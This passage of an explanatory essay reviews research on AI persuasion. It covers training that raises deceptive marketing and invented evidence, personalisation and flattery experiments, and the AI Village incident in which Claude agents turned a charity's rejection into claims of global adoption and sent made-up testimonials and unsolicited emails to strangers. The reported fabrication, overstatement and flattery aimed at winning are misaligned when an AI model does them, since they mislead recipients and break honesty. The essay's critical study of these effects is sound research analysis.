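The paper's abstract makes the results look more dramatic, partly because it combines figures from different runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama with RFT and the rise from Llama with TFB. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populist language. Only the social media figures come from a single model and training method.

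Relative increases also make rare problems look larger. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation was a change from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. El and Zou ran the check three times. In two runs the rate was 2.54% both before and after training, so the whole difference came from the third. With rates this low, if the judge wrongly flagged one honest pitch in a hundred, those mistakes would make up a large share of the cases, and a human check of 20 examples could easily miss them.

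Qwen's social media posts are much better evidence. The share containing invented figures rose from 1.66% to 4.79% with TFB, and results were similar in all three runs. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, although the source article reported at least 78. The change is small, but it makes the bombing sound slightly worse, and a reader scrolling past is unlikely to check it.

Llama's posts also became more popular under TFB, but the share with invented figures fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. In the sales task, RFT increased Qwen's misrepresentation without noticeably increasing its sales. Competitive training can encourage overstatement, but the size and direction of the effect depend on the model and the task.

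The effect also depends on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation in sales rose by an average of 18.0% relative to the original models, and populist language by 19.3%. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

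They also asked people to compare 49 pairs of sales pitches from the original Llama and the version trained with TFB. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to its win rate with simulated readers. This suggests that the training made the pitches more appealing to people, but it does not show that false claims help sell products. People were asked which description would make them more likely to buy, not whether the descriptions were accurate. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.60%, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would contain misrepresentation, so most of the advantage must have come from something else.

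### When the reader is hard to convince

No direct replication of *Moloch's Bargain* seems to have appeared, but *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) found a much larger effect in a related setting. The study used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. A model played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince a juror, played by another model. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check whether each fact came from the record.

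The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's estimated probability of guilt rose. With a stubborn juror, who started at 10%, 100 training steps increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86 for Qwen3 4B. The larger Qwen3 8B started at 0.37 and reached the same level. Invented facts increased from about one per trial to more than six, although the prompt included the instruction to "be honest about what you present". In a case about a stolen bag of clothes, the trained 4B model cited a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub, neither of which was in the evidence.

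Training with a stubborn juror seems to have encouraged the 4B model to invent evidence. It did so in nearly all trials, compared with 73% after training with a neutral juror. If honest evidence leaves a reader unconvinced, there is more to gain from inventing it. A sceptical funder might create the same incentive unless she checks the facts.

This juror could not check anything, and the researchers had told it that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so invention worked unusually well. Real jurors and directors are less trusting, so the sixfold increase is a poor guide to how much a model would invent in a real letter. It does show how quickly a model can learn in training to exploit a reader's trust.

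Some invention may be an error that training made more common, rather than deliberate deception. Wei and colleagues collected invented claims from different stages of training and asked the models whether each was a true fact about the case. Later models were worse than earlier ones at recognising the same inventions, and all the models did worse when asked in the middle of their argument.

Models can fail by losing track of what is true, but also by ignoring it. When the researchers also trained models to spot invented evidence, the models learned to do so almost perfectly but still used misleading and coercive strategies about as often as before. Other models wrote in their reasoning that certain strategies were forbidden and then used them anyway.

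Logical argument was associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but so were invented and distorted evidence. The reward did not depend on which of these the model used. Penalising the misleading and coercive strategies cut their use by more than half, but with the penalty the models became only about 27% more persuasive during training. The study counts compliments as a legitimate strategy, so the penalty would not apply to a letter that praised the director's "visionary leadership".

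### From small models to a named reader

The training results above come from small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) that learned mainly from simulated readers. Larger models may behave differently, and real readers may be harder to fool. But people often fail to notice that a model is steering them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) told five frontier models to promote certain books to real shoppers without labelling the books as sponsored. Only 22.3% of the shoppers reported any bias.

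The experiments also differ in how much the model knew about its reader. A pitch in *Moloch's Bargain* had to please most of 20 readers, and the model knew nothing about any of them as individuals. In the shop, the chatbot knew the one feature its customer needed and learned to claim exactly that feature. The letter to the director is more like the shop, because the model knows that she funds rural work. If a fundraising company trained a model on which letters won grants, the model would probably learn to exaggerate rural benefits most, since the director pays for those and must decide before seeing them. This is an inference, because none of these studies trained a model on a named recipient's responses.

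## How much personalisation and flattery persuade

A fundraising company that trained a model on winning letters would reinforce whatever had helped them win. The company has a strong reason to reward personal details and compliments if these greatly help persuade readers, but if they have little effect, it risks flattery and overstatement for almost no benefit.

Many experiments have tested the effect of personal details, but few have tested flattery. The participants mostly chatted with a model or read an advertisement, a political message or a charity's appeal. They were the people being persuaded, so the results are more relevant to the letter than studies of users who ask for advice. But none of them was deciding on a grant, so applying the results to the director is still an inference.

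### Early results on personalisation

For *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to suit readers' psychological profiles. Across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, these messages were significantly more persuasive than unpersonalised ones. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reported a similar advantage for political advertisements that matched readers' personalities.

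*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no such advantage. GPT-4 received each participant's demographic details in its prompt and wrote that person a political message on the spot. These messages persuaded people, but on average no more than messages GPT-4 had written for nobody in particular. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that this did not prove personalisation useless, because they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

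In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some of their opponents received demographic details about them. GPT-4 with these details raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent. That figure combines the effect of the details with the effect of debating GPT-4 rather than a person, so it strengthens the case for personalisation less than it seemed to.

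The fairer comparison is between GPT-4 with personal details and GPT-4 without them. The paper originally reported a significant difference here too, but only because of a calculation error. In an *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) put the gain in odds at 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The experiment was too small to tell whether personal details helped a great deal or not at all.

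### Personal details compared with facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 adults in the UK on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group.

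The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. In the simplest, the model received the participant's initial rating and their stated reasons for it. In the second, they also fine-tuned models on conversations that came with this information and nine further facts about each person, such as age and party. In the third, a reward model used all these details to choose the most persuasive of several drafts.

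On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points, and no method gained more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Other changes did more:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to pretrain the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 drafts (open models) | 2.32 |
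| Having a conversation with GPT-4o instead of reading one message from it | 2.94 |
| Using a version of GPT-4o with newer post-training | 3.50 |

The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personalisation contributed less than a twentieth of that. Choosing among drafts is the best-of-N selection described earlier, with predicted persuasion as the score. It helped commercial models less, adding only 0.63 points, perhaps because their drafts varied less.

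The prompt that asked for facts was the most effective of eight. It moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a prompt that simply told the model to be as persuasive as possible. *Moral reframing*, a kind of tailoring that presents an argument in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than this simple instruction. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. By that measure, personalising a conversation had about the same effect as adding one and a half claims.

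Many of the extra claims were false. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under other prompts. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings were close to those of professionals, judged 62% of its claims accurate under the fact prompt and 78% under the others. That is nine or ten false claims per conversation instead of about two. The fact prompt also lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Choosing the most persuasive drafts lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.22 percentage points.

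The false claims may have been a by-product of making more claims, rather than the reason people changed their minds. Telling Llama 3.1 405B to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of its claims that were inaccurate by only 2.51 percentage points.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move opinions by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average conversation in the study had 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. A developer who optimised only for persuasion would therefore raise the number of inaccurate claims per conversation from about one to six or seven, even without asking the model to lie.

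### Donations, advertisements and favours

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested something closer to fundraising. In each of two experiments, about 650 Americans read six short posts from cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts, and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some suited the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some suited a very different sort of person. For example, an older, religious conservative might read an appeal meant for a young, secular liberal.

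In the first experiment, personalised posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones, and wrongly personalised posts raised the least. In the second, personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, while generic and wrongly personalised posts received almost the same share (11.1% and 11.0%). Personalisation therefore earned each charity an extra quarter of a cent (d = 0.12, a very small effect). Still, readers in both experiments rated the model's wrongly personalised posts as less persuasive.

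Both experiments used the same GPT-4.5 posts, and readers in the second rated the personalised and generic ones almost identically (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7). The human writers changed from students trained in behavioural science, who wrote for all sorts of readers, to members of the public, who wrote for people like themselves and competed for a bonus. Personalisation may have helped in the second experiment because its human writers tailored their posts better, but this is only a guess, since the benefit did not differ significantly between human and model posts.

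Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, had GPT-3.5 write one-line phone advertisements for people high in openness or in neuroticism. Open readers rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5 after seeing the advertisement written for them, while other readers of it gave 3.69. Neurotic readers gave the advertisement written for them 3.77 and other readers gave it 4.15, though that difference may be due to chance. The experiment is weak evidence that tailoring persuades, because it compared different readers of the same advertisement and did not test a generic one. Open people may simply be keener on new phones.

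In a second experiment with 800 people, newer models produced advertisements that weren't tailored to individual readers, and 59.1% of participants preferred them to human-made ones. The models' advertisements did best when they appealed to expert authority (63.0%) or to popularity with other customers (62.5%). The advertised phone appears to be fictional, so these endorsements were presumably invented, and in a real advertisement they would be overstatement. Participants often praised how well the images and text went together, so some of the preference may have been for the images.

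Like the charity's letter, the posts that Chu and Huang (2025) studied in *Building AI Agents to Improve Job Referral Requests to Strangers* are requests to strangers for help. The posts come from an online forum where job seekers ask employees, mostly at technology companies, to refer them for a job. Chu and Huang trained a model to predict from the text whether a request would attract an offer of a referral, and then had GPT-5 mini rewrite the requests. Rewriting alone raised the predicted success rate of the weaker half from 39.2% to 42.6% but lowered that of the stronger half from 60.7% to 57.2%, so there was no gain on average. When GPT-5 mini also saw successful requests from similar people, the weaker half's predicted rate rose to 44.7%, a relative gain of 14%, and the stronger half's stayed about the same.

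No human readers judged the rewritten requests, and the prediction model was only roughly accurate. Given one successful and one unsuccessful request, it would rank the successful one higher about 68% of the time. The requests also addressed a whole forum, so the study is better evidence about good examples than about fitting a text to one reader.

### Why the results differ

The experiments on personalisation differed in what the writer knew about the reader, what the researchers compared the text with, and whether the reader could reply.

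| Study | Information about the reader | Comparison | Format | Benefit of personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Psychological profile | Messages without personalisation | Message | Significant |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographic details | Generic GPT-4 messages | Message | None found |
| Salvi and colleagues | Demographic details | GPT-4 without the details | Debate | Uncertain |
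| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Opinion, reasons and demographic details | Models without the details | Conversation | 0.43 points |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age, sex, politics and religiosity | Generic posts | Short post | Small, in one experiment of two |
| Meguellati and colleagues | Personality | Readers with other personalities | One-line advertisement | For openness only |

Personality seems to have been more useful than demographic details, perhaps because age and sex don't help much in predicting which argument a person will accept. But better information does not guarantee a large gain. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave models people's own reasons for their opinions, which ought to be very useful in an argument, but this increased persuasion by less than a point.

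In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) used more intrusive information, secretly giving a chatbot data on people's heart rate and pupil size during some conversations. The chatbot argued with 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets, who rated its persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 with the data and 2.33 without. However, the prompt that supplied the data also told the model to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, so that instruction may explain part of the difference, as instructions may also have done with Jain and colleagues' memory profiles.

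Personalisation also has less room to improve on a generic message that is already strong. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the influence of language models may come mainly from the quality of their generic messages. The ratings of GPT-4.5's charity posts fit this view. A study that compares personalised text with a weak generic message, or with no message, will make personalisation look more useful than it is.

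Even a model with no personal details can learn about the other person during a conversation. If someone objects to a tax because it would hurt small businesses, the model can address that concern in its next reply. Details supplied in advance may therefore add little. This suggests that personalisation would help more in a single message, such as a letter, which the model can't adjust to the reader's replies, but experiments with single messages are too inconsistent to confirm it.

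All of these experiments also leave out the possible benefit of keeping someone reading, because the researchers recruited people to read the messages. The director can stop after the first line. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. A first sentence about villages might keep the director reading even if it would do little to persuade someone who had to finish the letter.

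The fact that all 40 participants live in villages might also determine whether the charity is eligible, because the director's foundation funds rural work. It gives her a reason to consider the application, which an appeal to her age or personality would not. The small effects of demographic tailoring don't show that mentioning the villages is unimportant, but they do suggest that a fundraiser would gain little by collecting the director's age, politics and hobbies.

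### Flattery in persuasive conversations

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available data on flattery. Participants in four experiments answered 30 tricky questions, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, which had to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was right. The advisor was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. People ended up choosing the advisor's assigned answer in 83% of conversations with GPT-5 and 65% of those with a human, including cases where they had agreed from the start.

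Another model, GPT-5.5, labelled the tactics in 3,563 conversations. It found flattery in 32.7% of those with a model and 3.4% of those with a human advisor. But the 32.7% comes mostly from GPT-4.5. On comparable questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%, so GPT-5's rate was much closer to that of the human advisors.

Jones and colleagues then looked at conversations in which the participant initially disagreed with the model, and tested which tactics went with success. They reported odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 for flattery would mean that the odds of persuading someone were twice as high in conversations with flattery, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. They analysed flattery in three ways:

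| What the analysis covered | What it controlled for | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery anywhere in the conversation, without other tactics | Whether the assigned answer was true, the participant's initial confidence, and the experiment | 1.55 |
| Flattery and other tactics together | The same factors, the other tactics, and whether the participant disagreed or asked probing questions | 1.83 |
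| Flattery in the advisor's first message | The length of the participant's opening message, whether it was a statement or a question, and whether it disagreed or probed | 2.49 |

If advisors without flattery succeeded 70% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.83 would correspond to a success rate of 81% with flattery, and a ratio of 2.49 would correspond to 85%. Flattery was the only tactic that predicted success in all three analyses. The last two ratios measure flattery in different parts of the conversation, so they do not show one effect growing stronger as the controls improve.

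They also do not show that flattery caused the success. A participant might say "Oh, so it must be smoother", and the model might reply "You're spot on!" The labelling instructions counted that phrase as flattery, but the participant had already changed their mind. The analysis of first messages was meant to reduce this problem, but the participant had usually written something before the advisor's first message, and people who already had doubts may have been more likely to receive a compliment. The controls would account for open disagreement but could easily miss a hesitant tone.

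Such associations can be misleading. Advisors who acknowledged the participant's view, as in "I see why you'd think that, but...", had much lower odds of success (0.39). Acknowledgement probably did not put people off, because advisors had more reason to use it with people who kept disagreeing, and the association was no longer significant once the analysis included the participant's behaviour and the other tactics. The association between flattery and success remained significant in that analysis, but Jones and colleagues say that only an experiment that assigns flattery at random could firmly establish that it works.

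Bharadwaj and colleagues did add flattery to otherwise similar answers, and people preferred the flattering version only about half the time. They measured preference rather than persuasion, so the two results are compatible. Still, theirs is the closest controlled test, and it doesn't support a large average benefit from flattery.

Flattery also cannot explain much of GPT-5's lead over human advisors. GPT-5 flattered people in roughly 5 more conversations per 100 than they did. Even if every compliment raised the chance of success from 70% to 85%, the extra compliments would account for less than 1 percentage point of the 18-point lead.

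Misleading statements were the only other tactic that still predicted success when the researchers analysed the tactics together (odds ratio 1.58). Human raters agreed poorly about which statements were misleading, so this result is shaky. If it holds up, anyone training a persuasive model would have reason to worry more about misleading statements than about compliments.

### Why models out-persuade experts

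In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report that their AI systems moved political opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. They propose that models persuade people by giving them more information.

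The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In a second experiment, the researchers let the debaters practise against the AI and study what it would have written in their place. This reduced the AI's lead to 4.1 points. When the researchers also limited the AI to human length and speed, the lead disappeared, and the AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

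Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims they made explained 89% of the variation in how far they moved opinions, while the number of *accurate* claims explained only 75%. Shortening the AI's replies lowered people's ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, by nearly 12 points out of 100. Ratings related to warmth fell less, with people's sense that the AI understood them dropping by 6.8 points and their enjoyment by 6.4.

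The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Practice increased the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies they ended up making between four and five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters, who may have chosen better claims or explained them better. The experiment also changed the AI's speed, length and claims together, so it does not isolate the effect of any one of them.

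Making many claims may substitute for knowing the reader. One explanation Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues consider is that a longer list is more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. A model that makes 37 claims does not have to pick the one that will work. This would also help explain why personalisation added so little in long conversations. A one-page letter has room for only a few claims, so choosing the right ones should matter more there, though nobody seems to have tested this.

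In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm each tried to persuade people to donate part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model had instructions to explain, with concrete facts, what individual donations achieve. It raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with a control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. This fits the idea that information persuades donors, but it does not rule out charm, because people also found the model more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, and every version of it used facts. About four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

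### Relevant facts and a pleased reader

There is better evidence that information persuades people than that flattery does. In randomised experiments, models told to use more facts changed people's minds more, while the evidence for flattery is mainly correlational. Personal details help a little in some settings, probably most when they lead the writer to a fact that matters to the reader. For the charity, this favours the tailored draft, which starts with the villages, over the one that praises the director's "visionary leadership".

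Information can persuade even when it is false. In the study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had made things up. Jones and colleagues found something similar over repeated conversations. When participants never learned the right answers, they followed an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row about as often as one that had always been right. When they did learn the answers, they followed the unreliable advisor only 21% of the time and the reliable one 67%. The director will not get this feedback before she decides.

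This matters for a charity with very little to report. A model can find dozens of true things to say about immigration or taxes, but the walking programme has one modest result from 40 people. If the fundraising company rewarded letters for being informative and persuasive, the model would soon run out of true claims about the programme. It might stop calling the director a visionary but still overstate the result by telling her that the programme prevents falls.

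## How overstatement builds up when agents write to strangers

A model can arrive at "prevents falls" even if nobody rewards it for winning letters. Writing many letters and keeping notes on how they went may be enough. An *agent* is a language model inside a program that lets it act, for example by opening a web page or sending an email, and shows it the result before it chooses its next action. Because the model retains nothing between sessions, the program usually gives it a *memory*, a file of notes that the agent writes and later receives as part of its input. An exaggeration in those notes can end up in every later email.

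*There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) describes software, popular since early 2026, that lets people connect such an agent to their own email, phone and bank account. Evidence about what agents write to strangers still consists of individual incidents, which show what can go wrong but not how often it does with current models.

### From a rejection to a global rollout

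The best-documented incident comes from AI Village, a project in which the non-profit Sage gives several agents their own computers, internet access, a group chat and open-ended goals. *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky, November 2025) describes two weeks in which four Claude models (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 4.5) tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen reached anyone.

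The first goal was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. Opus 4.1 built an online tool that checks which benefits a person is eligible for, and all four agents wrote to charities to promote it. Only Heifer International answered. Two of its representatives replied, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Sonnet 4.5, and both turned the tool down.

Sonnet 4.5 noted the refusal in its *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while working something out. But it added that the reply "shows they read and reviewed our tool", although the charity had only explained that it could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. It called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already approve of a product. Over the following emails, the claims grew:

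| Agent | Claim in its emails | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer found the tool "valuable" | Heifer had declined it |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded | Another agent, OpenAI's o3, had tested this |
| Sonnet 4.5 | A senior director at Heifer had tested the tool | Heifer had reported no test |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Heifer had highlighted its potential for addiction recovery programmes | The agent invented this |
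| Haiku 4.5 | Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and one or two other charities were joining | The agent invented this |
| Opus 4.1 | Heifer had "validated" the tool and was "deploying globally" | Heifer had told Opus 4.1 itself that it was not interested |

A series of small overstatements can turn "no" into "deploying globally", though nobody would confuse the two directly. A charity that replies may have looked at the tool, and one that looked may have reviewed it. "Reviewed" is close to "validated", and a careless reader might assume that the charity uses a tool it has validated. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 3.7 had no reply of their own from Heifer to compare with what Sonnet 4.5 told them.

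The walking programme could have the same problem if its charity let an agent write to 30 foundations. Suppose one replies, "Thank you for telling us about this interesting pilot, but we are unable to fund it." The agent notes that a foundation called the pilot interesting, and ten letters later the director reads that "leading funders have recognised our programme".

### Why an error stays in the notes

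A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much memory can matter. Suppose an agent that works from the original replies has a 5% chance of making a certain false claim in any one email. If it goes back to those replies every time, 5% of its emails contain the claim. Now suppose that it works from its own notes, and that the claim stays in the notes once it has got there. The chance that the nth email contains it is

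1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 40% for the tenth email and 79% for the thirtieth. Four agents that share their notes have four chances to make the mistake in every round of emails. By the end of the tenth round, the chance that the claim is in their notes is 87%.

Corrections change this. Let e be the chance that an email introduces the claim when the notes are accurate, and c the chance that an email removes it when they are not. The share of emails with the claim, s, stops changing when errors and corrections balance, so that (1 − s) · e = s · c. This gives

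s = e / (e + c)

With e at 5%, the share settles at 50% if c is also 5%, and at 10% if c is 45%. So an agent that makes few mistakes can still send mostly false emails if it rarely goes back to check.

An agent has to shorten its notes as they grow, and it can also easily cut the warning that came with a claim, such as "made up for now". Tekofsky suspects that this happened to o3, which once got stuck while setting up a Twitter account and made up a name and password as placeholders. When Tekofsky compared the agents in the village, o3 stood out for inventing placeholder data and later treating it as real. A note that "Heifer declined, but may have reviewed the tool" could shrink to "Heifer reviewed the tool" in the same way.

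However, forgetting does not explain what Opus 4.1 wrote. Its notes contained both Sonnet 4.5's "social proof" and its own record of the rejection. The program put both in Opus 4.1's input every time, but Opus 4.1 did not use the record to correct the claim.

### Invented fans and testimonials

In the second project, the agents had to create a popular daily puzzle game like *Wordle*. They built a copy of the *New York Times* game *Connections* and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts about it. No agent had misreported a reply this time, but the emails still went wrong.

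Sonnet 4.5 overstated from the start. It told the maker of a gaming channel called Wanderbots that it had followed the channel "for years", although AI Village had existed only since April 2025. Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations across the country had deployed the game, and Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using it as a warm-up. Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials from teachers and player numbers.

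The goal probably contributed, because it asked for a *popular* game and the agents had no popularity to report. Before Sonnet 3.7 invented its figures, its chain of thought contained only the phrase "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which reads like a heading from a sales pitch template. Pitches usually include such a paragraph, so a model that imitates them will tend to write one even if it has no numbers. Many people also begin a letter asking a stranger for something by claiming to be a long-standing fan, so a model will tend to tell the foundation's director that the charity has "long admired" her work, whether or not it has.

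Apart from Sonnet 4.5, the agents wrote accurately at first and began making false claims after about five to ten emails. This doesn't establish that overstatement built up, because an agent with a constant 10–20% chance of a false claim in each email would also make its first one after five to ten emails on average. If overstatement did build up, later claims would become more frequent or stronger, as they did in the emails about Heifer. Even for those emails, Tekofsky gives striking examples, not a count of false claims by position in the sequence.

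The comparison with other companies' models is even weaker, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent only seven emails each. GPT-5 made much the same claims about Heifer and invented endorsements, and Tekofsky thinks it might have become as extravagant as the Claude models if it had sent dozens. All seven of Gemini's emails were truthful, but that may be only because it sent so few. An agent with a 10% chance of making a false claim in each email would send seven truthful ones almost half the time (0.9⁷ = 48%).

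### Whether the agents were lying

Tekofsky avoids the word "lies" for these emails. Calling a false statement a lie requires some evidence that the writer knew it was false and meant the reader to believe it. Sage had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each and had not found one case in which an agent wrote in its chain of thought that it would lie and then did so. But a chain of thought is an incomplete record of what produced an answer, so this doesn't rule out that the agents lied.

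Opus 4.1's notes come closest to such evidence, since they show that it had the correct information. The most obvious explanation is what Tekofsky calls "doublethink", in which the model held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. The model may instead have trusted a colleague's summary more than its own record, or the request for a persuasive email may have made the more useful of the two notes more likely to appear in the text. In the last case, the model would resemble the shop assistant that Liang, Hu and colleagues trained, whose claims to customers no longer reliably matched its own answers to direct questions.

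To partly separate these explanations for the false claim sent to the charity, researchers could give Opus 4.1 the same notes and ask it whether Heifer had adopted the tool, without mentioning any email. If it answered no but still wrote "deploying globally" in its emails, confusion alone would be a poor explanation. If it answered yes, the notes had misled it before it wrote the email.

### Gratitude on request

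The emails to charities and journalists drew little public attention, but the agents' activity on 25 December 2025 drew more. Their goal that day was "Do random acts of kindness". Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the project's logs to reconstruct how Claude Opus 4.5 pursued this goal.

The agent, Opus 4.5, decided to thank famous programmers. It wrote to Anders Hejlsberg at 10.14, to Guido van Rossum, who created the language Python, at 10.28, and to Rob Pike at 10.43. Pike helped create the language Go and UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text on the web. The agent found his address in the public record of changes to Go's code. It confirmed that it had completed what it called "Act #3" by checking that its "Sent" folder had gone from 58 emails to 59. Then it started looking for a fourth person to thank.

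Its email expressed "deep gratitude" for Pike's "extraordinary contributions to computing". It named his programming language, two text editors, an operating system and the books he wrote with Brian Kernighan, and it thanked him for showing that good solutions often come from removing complexity. Pike did these things, and few people in computing would call the praise excessive.

Pike wrote on the social network Bluesky that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry. He objected to an industry that spends trillions on equipment he considers toxic and then has its machines thank him "for striving for simpler software".

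Rich Hickey, who created the language Clojure, received a similar email from Claude Haiku 4.5. In his public reply, *Thanks AI!*, he replaced most of its text with his own description, "sycophantic blather worthy of a third grader's homework assignment". He also sarcastically thanked AI companies for, among other things, destroying education and eliminating entry-level jobs. Any email from an AI system would have provoked some of this anger, whether or not it was flattering. But Hickey also complained more specifically that the email expressed "an emotion unfelt, with no intention whatsoever".

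That complaint would apply even to an accurate email. The claim to have followed Wanderbots "for years" is false, and an agent that checked its facts would have had to delete it. The email to Pike would pass such a check, because its only doubtful statement is the one about gratitude. People disagree about whether a model can feel grateful, but no person felt grateful to Pike and asked for help telling him so. Sage's staff set the goal, and Opus 4.5 chose Pike because it needed someone for Act #3.

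An accurate compliment can express a person's own gratitude even if a model wrote every word. If the charity worker reads one of the director's reports, learns something from it and asks a model to put her thanks into a sentence, the thanks are hers. Her agent could also find the report, summarise it and send the same sentence without her knowledge, in which case nobody at the charity would have thought about the director's work. A check that compares praise with the facts, as the SYPR benchmark does, cannot detect this difference.

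Some senders lie about who is giving the praise. In October 2026 the neuroscientist Russ Poldrack received an email from somebody who claimed to be the bestselling author David Epstein and to have loved his book. The book may have deserved the praise, but Epstein had not sent the email. Poldrack (2026) recounts in *Digging into an AI-enabled author scam* that he answered in earnest in case it was real, and only gradually became fairly sure that a language model was writing the messages for a scammer.

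### What the project changed

Besides Pike and Hickey, van Rossum and the programmer Dan Abramov also complained, according to AI Village's own summary, which It's FOSS quotes in *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*. According to the same summary, the agents took the goal to mean sending "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers". GPT-5.2 had meanwhile thanked The Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches computing skills to researchers, in an email that ended by telling the team no reply was needed. People who are annoyed by such an email are more likely to post about it than people who are indifferent or pleased, so these reactions do not show what the typical recipient thought.

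Adam Binksmith, who helped create AI Village, told Willison that the project had added an instruction to the agents' prompt not to send unsolicited emails, and had also messaged them to say so. He conceded that it should probably have done this earlier, when the agents were writing to charities. The agents kept their email accounts because the project wants to see how well they handle real tasks, such as running an online shop. After the complaints, the agents turned to plans that asked for people's consent first, and built a prototype of an opt-in service.

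Willison thinks the fault lay in letting the agents write to strangers without a person reviewing the emails, and he considers their factual mistakes a side issue. His objection covers the accurate email to Pike as well as the false ones about Heifer, whereas a ban on false statements would cover only the false ones.

### Agents in search of money

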